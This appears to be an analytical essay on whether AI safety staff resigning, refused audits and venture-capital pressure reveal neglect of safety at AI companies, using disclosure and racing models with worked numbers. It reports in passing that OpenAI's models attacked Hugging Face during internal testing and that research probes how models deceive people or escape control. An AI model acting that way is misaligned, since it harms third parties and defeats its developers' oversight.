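Grossman also suggested that a warranty can take the place of proof when a fact is too expensive to prove. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but will notice if it breaks down. A maker of good cars loses little by promising to pay when that happens, so buyers should be wary of a maker that offers less than full cover. An AI company that keeps auditors away from its weights for fear of theft could likewise accept liability for the harm its models cause. If it also fights liability, fear of theft explains only its refusal of the audit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many people whom an AI model might harm never bought anything from its maker and so have no warranty to judge.

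### The statement against Anthropic

The best-known recent accusation of neglect, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, does not rely on departures or refused audits. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

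*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's three charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The center is still inferring hidden priorities from visible conduct. Grossman's sceptical buyer would make the same inference, particularly from the second charge, because a company that expected to keep a promise would have little reason to withdraw it.

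Anthropic had answered similar criticism after Coxon's resignation. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it said its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development. The center accuses Anthropic of weakening that policy. Outsiders can read the policy both sides are arguing over, but they can't easily check how Anthropic behaves when safety and speed conflict.

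More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, also signed; Grossman's 1981 result generalises one that he and Hart published in 1980. The signers hold strikingly different views, but most of them give up far less by signing than an employee does by resigning. Few of those named on the site list a past job at an AI developer, so their number adds little inside knowledge.

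Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although the institute's own index had ranked Anthropic first in July. A company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be careful enough. So evidence that Anthropic falls short of an acceptable standard doesn't show that it is worse than OpenAI or xAI.

### What the view predicts

If protest resignations are a real warning, companies that have them should also have more serious neglect and harm, after allowing for the size of the safety team. These resignations should predict trouble better than ordinary turnover does, and those in which people gave up the most should predict it best. They should also come before any public accident, because a resignation after one gives outsiders little information they couldn't have guessed.

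Refusals should likewise be more common at neglectful companies, especially where agreeing to an audit would have been easy and competitors agreed to one. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, including those that have refused them until then. If the unravelling argument is right, auditors should find worse practices at those companies than at the ones that accepted audits voluntarily. If they find no difference, the earlier refusals were poor evidence of neglect.

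Such comparisons work only if some companies are more careful than others. Bengio, Benton and Coxon all suspect that competition has made the whole industry neglectful. If they are right, comparing AI companies could show little difference even though the danger is real, and a fair test would also have to include other industries.

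## The case that these signals mislead

Sceptics argue that resignations and refused audits have many causes other than neglect, so they may occur at careful companies nearly as often as at neglectful ones, and sometimes more often. Sceptics can argue this while accepting that safety staff know a great deal and that companies like to hide bad results.

### Companies can only lose the people they hired

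A company without a safety team can't have safety staff resign, but one that hires a hundred people who worry about AI will probably lose a few of them publicly every so often, even if its managers listen to them.

Suppose a safety researcher has a 3% chance of resigning in protest in a given year at a careful company and a 6% chance at a neglectful one, and that researchers decide independently. If the careful company employs 100 safety researchers, it has a 95% chance of at least one protest resignation that year. If the neglectful company employs only 10, its chance is 46%. An outsider who heard only that someone had quit in protest should then think the company is more likely to be the careful one.

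AI companies hire people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, divides their staff into people who believe AI will kill everyone unless they help and people who would rather build superhuman AI than do anything else. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes the response of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He still worked at Anthropic, so a fear of extinction can't by itself explain why Coxon left.

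Dividing resignations by team size would help, but the rate can still mislead. One resignation from a team of ten gives a rate of 10%, which may be chance. Companies can also close a team, after which nobody can resign from it. OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, lasted less than a year before both its leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it, according to Fortune (2024). A count of later departures would have made OpenAI look better. It is also unclear which staff to count. Coxon worked on pre-training, so a tally of safety staff would leave out the best-known protest resignation of 2026.

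Still, hiring can't be the whole explanation. If protest resignations depended only on how many worried people a company employs, Anthropic should have had many such resignations, since it has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Yet Fortune noted in September that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until Coxon's, and that most had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's conduct may have given its staff less to protest about, or they may have been more loyal and put off leaving for the reason Hirschman gave.

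Outsiders also hear much more about some departures than others. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) calls Coxon's exit a "fairly innocuous event" of a familiar kind. Earlier warnings had mostly gone unnoticed outside a small community. By September, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made the public more receptive, and Coxon's post drew about 140 million views. Anyone who judged Anthropic by the headlines would have concluded that it had suddenly become much worse, although much of the change was in how receptive the public was.

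### Rivals, money and computing power

Many researchers who leave aren't protesting. The clearest recent example comes from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded and runs. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired three members of the startup's founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all former OpenAI employees. The next day, at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy also for OpenAI.

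Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report several explanations for the departures, none of which concerns safety. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the startup's staff told them that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Established companies can offer more cash, less risky shares and more of the specialised chips that research requires. The same researcher mentioned frustration over the startup's unclear product plans, though this had eased by then. The researcher also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to hurt a competitor's fundraising, because venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave.

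The public accounts of Zoph's exit conflict with each other. Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him that Wednesday. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Zoph later left OpenAI again, without a public explanation.

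Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left Thinking Machines later in the year. She said the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. The reason she gave is compatible with her new job, but an outsider could have inferred little from that reason alone about where she was going.

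Large companies lose people in the same way. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his Character.AI team, then lost him to OpenAI. Two days after Shazeer announced his move, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. According to Axios, researchers want high pay, computing power, influence over what a company builds, and shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing. Some also expect AI to automate much of their work soon and want to sell their expertise while it is scarce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that new recruits are joining for the money.

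Safety can be one reason a researcher moves to a competitor. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* includes whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly in the researchers' "complicated calculus". A move can therefore carry some information about safety even if the researcher never mentions it, but outsiders have no good way to separate safety concerns from pay.

Ordinary turnover makes departures at careful and neglectful companies look more alike. In the earlier example, 8 of every 100 safety staff at neglectful companies and 2 of every 100 at careful ones resigned in protest. If another 20 of every 100 leave each kind of company for better offers, and outsiders can't tell why anyone left, they see 28 departures per 100 staff at neglectful companies and 22 at careful ones. The likelihood ratio falls from four to about 1.3.

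### Resignation letters as advertisements

Outsiders could count only the departures that come with a stated protest, but sceptics distrust those too. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, writes that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a new startup that promises to be safer. If a public protest helps someone find their next job, they give up less by resigning than it appears.

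Jan Leike's career broadly fits this description. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and within weeks had a job at Anthropic that Fortune called almost identical. But a researcher who believed that OpenAI neglected safety, and that Anthropic did not, would have done the same.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) extends the suspicion to warnings of extinction in general. Its author, Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who give these warnings present their own work as supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment. On this view, a researcher's frightening resignation could even raise the value of the company they left.

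These charges don't fit everyone. Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough for any shares to vest, so he would not profit if his warning raised the company's value, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon also said he was leaving the industry. Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation from Anthropic in February prompted Landymore's remark, hoped to study poetry, and Landymore conceded that any ulterior motive Sharma had seemed to have little to do with AI. What people do after leaving is therefore a rough check on whether their protest was an advertisement.

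### What an audit costs a careful company

Grossman's argument that a company with good results will disclose them assumes that disclosure costs nothing. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost. Zhu (2015) explains the model in a set of lecture slides, *Discretionary Disclosure*. A manager privately learns something about an asset's value and decides whether to publish it. Publishing reduces that value by a fixed amount, for instance because competitors can use the information, so the manager publishes only news good enough to make up for the loss. If the manager says nothing, traders can't tell whether the news was bad or just not good enough to be worth publishing.

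To apply this to audits, suppose again that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company that accepts an audit gets its true score minus the cost, *c*. As before, outsiders give a company that refuses the average score of all that refuse, which is *t*/2 if every company below some threshold *t* refuses. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

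If an audit costs 10, every company that scores below 20 refuses. Refusing is worth 10, so a company that scores 19 refuses because an audit would leave it with 9, while one that scores 21 accepts because an audit would leave it with 11. If an audit costs 50, every company refuses, because an audit would leave even a perfect company with only 50, the score outsiders assume for a company that says nothing. This result depends on scores having a maximum. Verrecchia assumed normally distributed values, which have no upper limit, so some values are always high enough to publish.

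The table shows what a refusal reveals at different costs if companies below 25 count as neglectful, as in the earlier example.

| Cost of an audit | Who refuses | Share of neglectful companies refusing | Share of careful companies refusing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 20 | 80% | 0% | unlimited |
| 20 | below 40 | 100% | 20% | 5 |
| 30 | below 60 | 100% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 40 | below 80 | 100% | 73% | 1.4 |
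| 50 | everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Refusing an audit is strong evidence against a company when the audit would be easy to accept, but that evidence weakens as the burden of the audit grows, and eventually becomes worthless. Audits burden AI companies in at least three ways. Direct access to a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Auditors may also learn trade secrets and could later work for a competitor, since AI companies recruit from the same small pool. Apple is already suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, over claims that OpenAI used internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. Finally, audits take up staff time, because engineers have to set up secure access and answer questions. Thorough tests may also need computing capacity, which established companies often complain of lacking, according to Kahn and Goldman.

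A score from 0 to 100 doesn't show these risks, which vary with the request. Letting a tester send questions to a finished model exposes no weights and few secrets, so refusing this belongs near the top of the table. Refusing to hand over the weights belongs further down. Excusing every refusal because weights are valuable ignores this difference, and so does condemning every refusal.

Disclosure may also be most costly for the companies that outsiders have most to learn about. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies firms for which having more private information also makes disclosure more costly. AI companies are plausibly like this, because the one with the strongest unreleased model knows the most that the public doesn't and has the most to lose if its methods get out. Its refusal would be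 harder to interpret than the same refusal from a company well behind it.

### How far two signals should move an estimate

Even if both signals carry some information, they are weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies neglect safety, and that protest resignations happen at 40% of the neglectful companies and 20% of the careful ones. Protest resignations would then happen at 120 neglectful companies and 140 careful ones. An outsider who learns of one should raise the estimated chance that the company neglects safety from 30% to 120 out of 260, or 46%.

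Suppose that 60% of the neglectful companies and 40% of the careful ones also refuse an audit, a ratio of 1.5. Then 72 neglectful companies and 56 careful ones show both signals, and the estimated chance that such a company is neglectful rises to 56%. An outsider who called every such company neglectful would be wrong 44% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ratios.

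The 56% estimate also depends on the signals being independent, meaning that among companies of the same kind, those with a protest resignation are no more likely than the rest to refuse an audit. This is doubtful, because a researcher may resign over a refused audit, or a company afraid of leaks may both shut out inspectors and annoy its own staff. If a refusal always accompanied a protest resignation and never occurred without one, it would add no information, and the estimate would stay at 46%.

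The result depends even more on the ratio for resignations. If careful companies lose staff in protest as often as neglectful ones, a resignation leaves the estimate at 30%, and an independent refusal then raises it only to 39%. If careful companies have teams of 100 and neglectful ones have teams of 10, as in the first example of this section, news of a protest resignation should lower the estimate to about 17%.

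### Judging departures one by one

People who trust these signals can accept most of these objections to raw departure counts. They would look instead at the reasons people give for leaving, how senior they are, and whether several leave for the same reason.

Stated reasons help most when other people can check them. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the technology newsletter Platformer complained of "high-level hand-wringing" from signers of the June 2024 open letter. Coxon was more specific. He said the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his assertions. Other cases are harder to settle. OpenAI said it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, for discriminating against a male employee. Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned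 "adult mode" for ChatGPT, called the accusation "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026).

People's reasons for leaving can also answer the argument about hiring. A post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their reasons varied, and included military work and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside the companies. But they had known about the dangers of AI before they joined, and had since lost trust in the companies. That loss of trust can explain why they left when they did, which their earlier worry can't. However, the sample is small and biased, because the magazine chose these eight people for having left, and colleagues who kept their trust would have been a useful comparison.

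Senior staff are more likely to have seen the decisions they complain about, so seniority strengthens a specific complaint. It adds little to a departure without one, because senior staff are also the people competitors pay most to hire. In Leike's case, Fortune had reported that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised. A broken promise of that kind is better evidence than a senior researcher's resignation because it directly concerns how the company treated safety.

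Several departures close together may not share a safety cause, even though they look more serious than one. Thinking Machines lost at least five people in a week, but at least four of them went to the same competitor, and Axios notes that one prominent hire can lead to others. Tech Brew (2026) reports that at least four leading figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. Their reasons had little in common. Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises", while Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Poaching would be a poor explanation if several people left one company over the same safety problem and went to different places. If three such resignations each had a likelihood ratio of two and were fully independent, they would raise a 30% estimate to 77%. Colleagues talk to each other, however, so the right figure is probably between that and the 46% for a single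 resignation.

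## The case that venture funding is the cause, and the case against

Resignations and refused audits can at best show that a company neglects safety. Critics of venture capital argue that the cause is investors who need enormous returns within a few years and so push companies to release models before they are safe. Their opponents reply that competition would make companies rush however they were funded, and that investors' money can also make AI safer.

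### How venture money could make a company hurry

A venture fund's success depends on one or two companies that return at least ten times the money invested, as Broughman and Wansley explain in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023). A company that sells for twice what investors paid hardly changes the fund's result. Investors therefore want each company to take the path with the best chance of enormous growth, even if that path makes failure more likely.

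Founders are often more cautious than their investors, because a fund spreads its money over many companies and a founder usually has just one. But the usual contract gives founders a reason to gamble, because it leaves them little from a modest sale. Suppose investors paid $40 million for half of a company, and their preferred shares entitle them to get that sum back first. If the company sells for $50 million, the investors take $40 million, and the founders and staff share $10 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investors convert to ordinary shares and each side gets $500 million.

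Venture funds also have deadlines, since they usually last about ten years and should have returned their investors' money by then. Between 2011 and 2023, American startups took on average five to eight years from their first venture investment to a stock market listing, according to industry figures that Weiss (2026) cites in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Investors also pay in stages. Each round typically covers the next 12 to 24 months, and the company has to reach agreed milestones before the following one. It is also expected to exceed its last valuation, and if existing investors won't pay again, new ones take that as a warning. Companies can show investors a product launch more easily than an accident that didn't happen.

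Besides their board seats, investors often hold vetoes over major decisions, such as selling the company at a low price. Broughman and Wansley nevertheless report that founders now keep control for longer than they used to, and that some venture firms have promised never to replace them. They interpret this as an unspoken bargain in which founders pursue risky strategies and investors, in return, let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs in bad times and ease their exit if the company fails. One such strategy is "blitzscaling", growing so fast that the company sells unfinished products and neglects compliance. If this account is right, investors rarely need to order anyone to skip a safety test, because they have already chosen and rewarded founders who take risks.

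Finally, the law limits shareholders' liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but no more, however much harm the company does.

### An illustrative investment

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a stake in an AI startup. The stake will be worth $1 billion if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 10% if the company rushes and 6% if it is careful. The chance that it causes $10 billion of harm to the public is 2% if it rushes and 0.2% if it is careful.

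| | Rushing | Being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the stake | $100 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm to the public | $200 million | $20 million |
| Stake minus harm | −$100 million | +$40 million |

The fund's $10 million is spent either way, and rushing is worth $40 million more to the fund than taking care. But rushing also adds $180 million of expected harm, so care is better by $140 million once that harm is counted. The fund would prefer care if it had to pay more than about 22% of any harm ($40 million of the $180 million), but limited liability protects it from having to do so.

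The only benefit in the example is the value of this one stake. If success were worth more than $4.5 billion in total to everyone, including customers and other shareholders, rushing would be better for society too. Critics of venture capital therefore have to argue that the possible harm is large compared with everything the company might achieve.

Those who blame venture funding also have to explain why venture funds in particular are at fault. A founder, an employee with shares, or Google would face the same figures if they held the same stake. Venture funding adds deadlines, payment in stages and the spreading of risk across companies. A fund with twenty independent stakes like this one has an 88% chance of at least one success if all the companies rush, and a 71% chance if all are careful. If these features matter, we would expect startups to hurry most when their cash is running out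 or a funding round is near.

In *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that people who invest billions in AI expect a hundredfold return, and that this has started a "capital-fueled race to build the largest models". Google, by contrast, raised only $36 million in venture capital on its way to dominance. But O'Reilly accepts that training large models is expensive, and his essay is mainly about monopoly. Its example of bad behaviour is OpenAI's reported use of pirated copyrighted material, which suggests that a company in a hurry cuts corners, but not that it skips safety tests.

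### A race with no investors in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition alone could make developers careless. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

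A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team has also made a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

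*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Venture capital could make such a race more dangerous by paying for more teams or by giving each team more to lose. But a government laboratory or a charity with as much to lose would cut safety by the same amount, so removing the investors wouldn't necessarily end the race.

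In this model, if the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams take more risks when they can see that the race is close. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing how capable unreleased models are, but not about publishing how carefully companies test them.

Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In that paper's model, when the risk is high, each of two companies wants to stop only if the other does. They then have to coordinate, which is easier than resolving a conflict of interest.

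A second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), qualifies the 2013 result more directly. In its model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or restraint. If it is high, only restraint lasts, with the leader pausing until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Profit-seeking companies in the model can therefore slow down without a regulator. Secrecy makes this harder because a company can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds, so in this model information helps.

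This result depends on the disaster ruining the companies. In the investment example, the public bears the $10 billion harm and the fund can lose only its stake. So the result is more reassuring about catastrophes that would destroy the AI industry than about harms that mostly hit other people.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing: the commercial prize for arriving first, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. The model covers the period from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they put into capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the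 prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of that gap, but its share averages 65% across the two possible orders of removal.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, so the figures only illustrate the argument. If the prize matters most, replacing one company's investors would achieve little, since its rivals would still want to win. In the model, rivals slow down only partly when one company holds back. A company's position in the race may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

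### Structures meant to resist investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit investors' power through their legal structures. Both are now public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that allows directors to be careful but does little to make them. Courts accept almost any balance between purpose and profit, as long as the directors who chose it were informed and had no personal interest in the decision. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the company neglects its mission, and according to Weiss, no such suit has been reported in Delaware, where most startups incorporate.

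OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors, but investors and employees hold ordinary shares, and the caps appear to be gone.

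In the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the five trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Even under that design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

In the investment example, capping returns at 100 times the fund's $10 million stake changes nothing, because the stake could not be worth more than $1 billion anyway. A cap of 20 times limits the stake to $200 million, which makes rushing worth $20 million to the fund and care worth $12 million. The fund still gains more by rushing, but the difference falls from $40 million to $8 million, so a mild concern for the public could be enough to make it choose care.

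### What Weiss thinks these structures miss

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues that such structures don't account for informal control. Anyone who supplies something a startup can't do without has power over the startup, whatever its voting rules. Investors can withhold the next round of funding, technology companies can withhold computing power, and a star founder can threaten to leave.

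Weiss illustrates this with a board that cares only about the public good. Its startup has nearly run out of money. The startup could add a safety feature that would raise its product's net value to society by 10, but an investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | The board's choice if free | The board's choice under pressure | Loss to society |
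|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the threat works because the board wants to do what is best for the public. An imperfect product is better for the public than none, so the board gives in.

The threat has to be believable, though. In the earlier example, a careful company was still worth $60 million to the fund on average, while a closed one would be worth nothing. The fund would therefore lose money by letting it close, unless keeping it alive cost more than $60 million. Startups that other investors are eager to fund can also ignore the threat. Weiss's argument therefore applies best to obscure startups with few other potential investors, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

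Weiss's main real example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the employees threatened to quit, investors applied pressure, and Microsoft announced that Altman would join it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had supported the dismissal lost their seats. Formal control clearly gave the board little power that week. But the employees' threat was at least as important as the investors' pressure, so the episode is weak evidence against venture capital in particular.

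Weiss also doubts that independent directors make better decisions. A board can fail because its members want something other than the public good, or because they want it but misjudge the risks. Outsiders with no shares are less likely to have the wrong aims, but they may be more likely to misjudge the risks, because founders know the technology better. They might even block a safe product because they distrust the founders' honest advice. Technical knowledge matters more for some products than for others. It is needed to judge whether an AI that controls missiles might disobey, but judging whether a music recommender narrows people's tastes takes an understanding of society. An independent audit could supply some of the missing technical knowledge, so a board of outsiders has a particular reason to want one.

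Caps on returns can also backfire. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and two shareholders own half each. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. A shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. If the other shareholder's return is capped at $50 million, that person gets either $50 million or $45 million. This is an average loss of $2.5 million, which gives the capped shareholder a financial reason to oppose the feature.

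Caps on investors' returns restrain technology corporations even less, because they often invest to get early access to a startup's technology or to sell it computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. About 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023 came through deals that included corporate investors.

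Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile but not useless, and that they make it harder for ordinary startups to attract money and staff. In a shorter piece for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Weiss suggested that they may work better as public relations than as enforcement. So outsiders should treat a protective structure as weak evidence of care until they know whose departure could cripple the company.

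### How private money could make AI safer

Defenders of private funding argue first that research is expensive. Researchers need access to the most capable models, and the chips to run them, to find out how those models deceive people or escape control. Donations have not covered these costs. OpenAI started with $1 billion in pledges, but in 2019 it justified taking investors' money by saying it would need billions for computing power and staff.

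But investors' money pays for capability as well as safety. In Gan's model, each company initially uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. Raising that share to 25% at every company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller reduction than the common limit on capability research produces. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, safety researchers need time more than money.

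A second defence is that carelessness is bad for business. Weiss points out that safety failures bring bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators, which a small startup is less able to survive than a large corporation. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. These pressures should work well for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for.

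It works less well for the $10 billion disaster. Suppose such a disaster would always strike a company that was otherwise going to succeed and wipe out the fund's stake. The chance of a payout then falls from 10% to 8% if the company rushes, and from 6% to 5.8% if it is careful. Rushing is still worth more to the fund, at $80 million compared with $58 million for being careful. Insurance would change this only if the company had to buy cover for far more than it owns, and it has little reason to buy that much unless a law or a large customer requires it.

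The third defence is that gradual release exposes a model's faults early. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of every 100,000. A company that runs 1,000 test conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. If the company then gives 10,000 people access and each has ten conversations, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. If it instead opened the model to everyone and people held 100 million conversations, the fault would appear about 1,000 times. A series of small releases can therefore be safer than one big launch after a long wait, and investors who want to see products early may encourage companies to release this way.

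This argument works well for faults that users notice and engineers can fix. It is much weaker where a single failure does lasting damage, such as giving someone real help with a biological weapon, or where the company can't recall the model because it has published the weights. It also doesn't cover what happens before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer could have found the problem.

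Investors can also demand care themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the second, of $580 million. Weiss describes both as known advocates of taking extinction risks seriously. Such investors are unusual, but they show that private funding can come from people who care about safety.

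In November 2023, more than thirty ordinary venture firms, including General Catalyst, also signed voluntary commitments drawn up by Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit. They agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage practices such as risk forecasting and product safety testing at the startups they fund, and to consult the list of commitments when choosing investments. A firm can do both without ever turning down a careless startup, so a signature alone is weak evidence that the firm demands care.

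Venture firms also have a motive to stay quiet. They compete for a reputation as friendly to founders, and Broughman and Wansley report that the firms almost never sue founders or criticise them in public. That reluctance should make it harder for them to insist on a safety test, but also harder to insist on an early launch. A contract that let an investor block a release until outside testers had finished would be much better evidence of care than a signed pledge. According to Weiss, Delaware law already gives companies wide freedom to grant such vetoes.

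## What is known about safety staff leaving AI companies

Most well-documented departures of safety staff are from OpenAI and Anthropic. News coverage tends to lump together four kinds of event. In a protest resignation, someone quits and publicly criticizes the company's handling of risk. In the second kind, someone takes a similar job at a competitor, often without mentioning safety. In the third, the company dissolves a team, though it may keep every member and give them other work. In a dismissal, the company decides who leaves, so outsiders learn little about the employee's views until both sides explain what happened.

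### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever, a co-founder, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

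Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term dangers of AI and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He didn't think those who left had coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety. Goldman lists ten others who had left, and quotes a public complaint about safety from only one of them, Leike.

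A count like this is much stronger evidence than a single unexplained departure, which had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in the earlier example. At that example's yearly departure rates of 28% and 22%, losing 14 of 30 people is about eight times as probable at the neglectful company if each person decides independently. The decisions probably weren't independent, since OpenAI closed a whole team in the middle of this period and the team's leaders left together, so the true ratio should be well below eight. Kokotajlo was also a critic of the company, and he gave no figure for how many of its other staff left in the same months.

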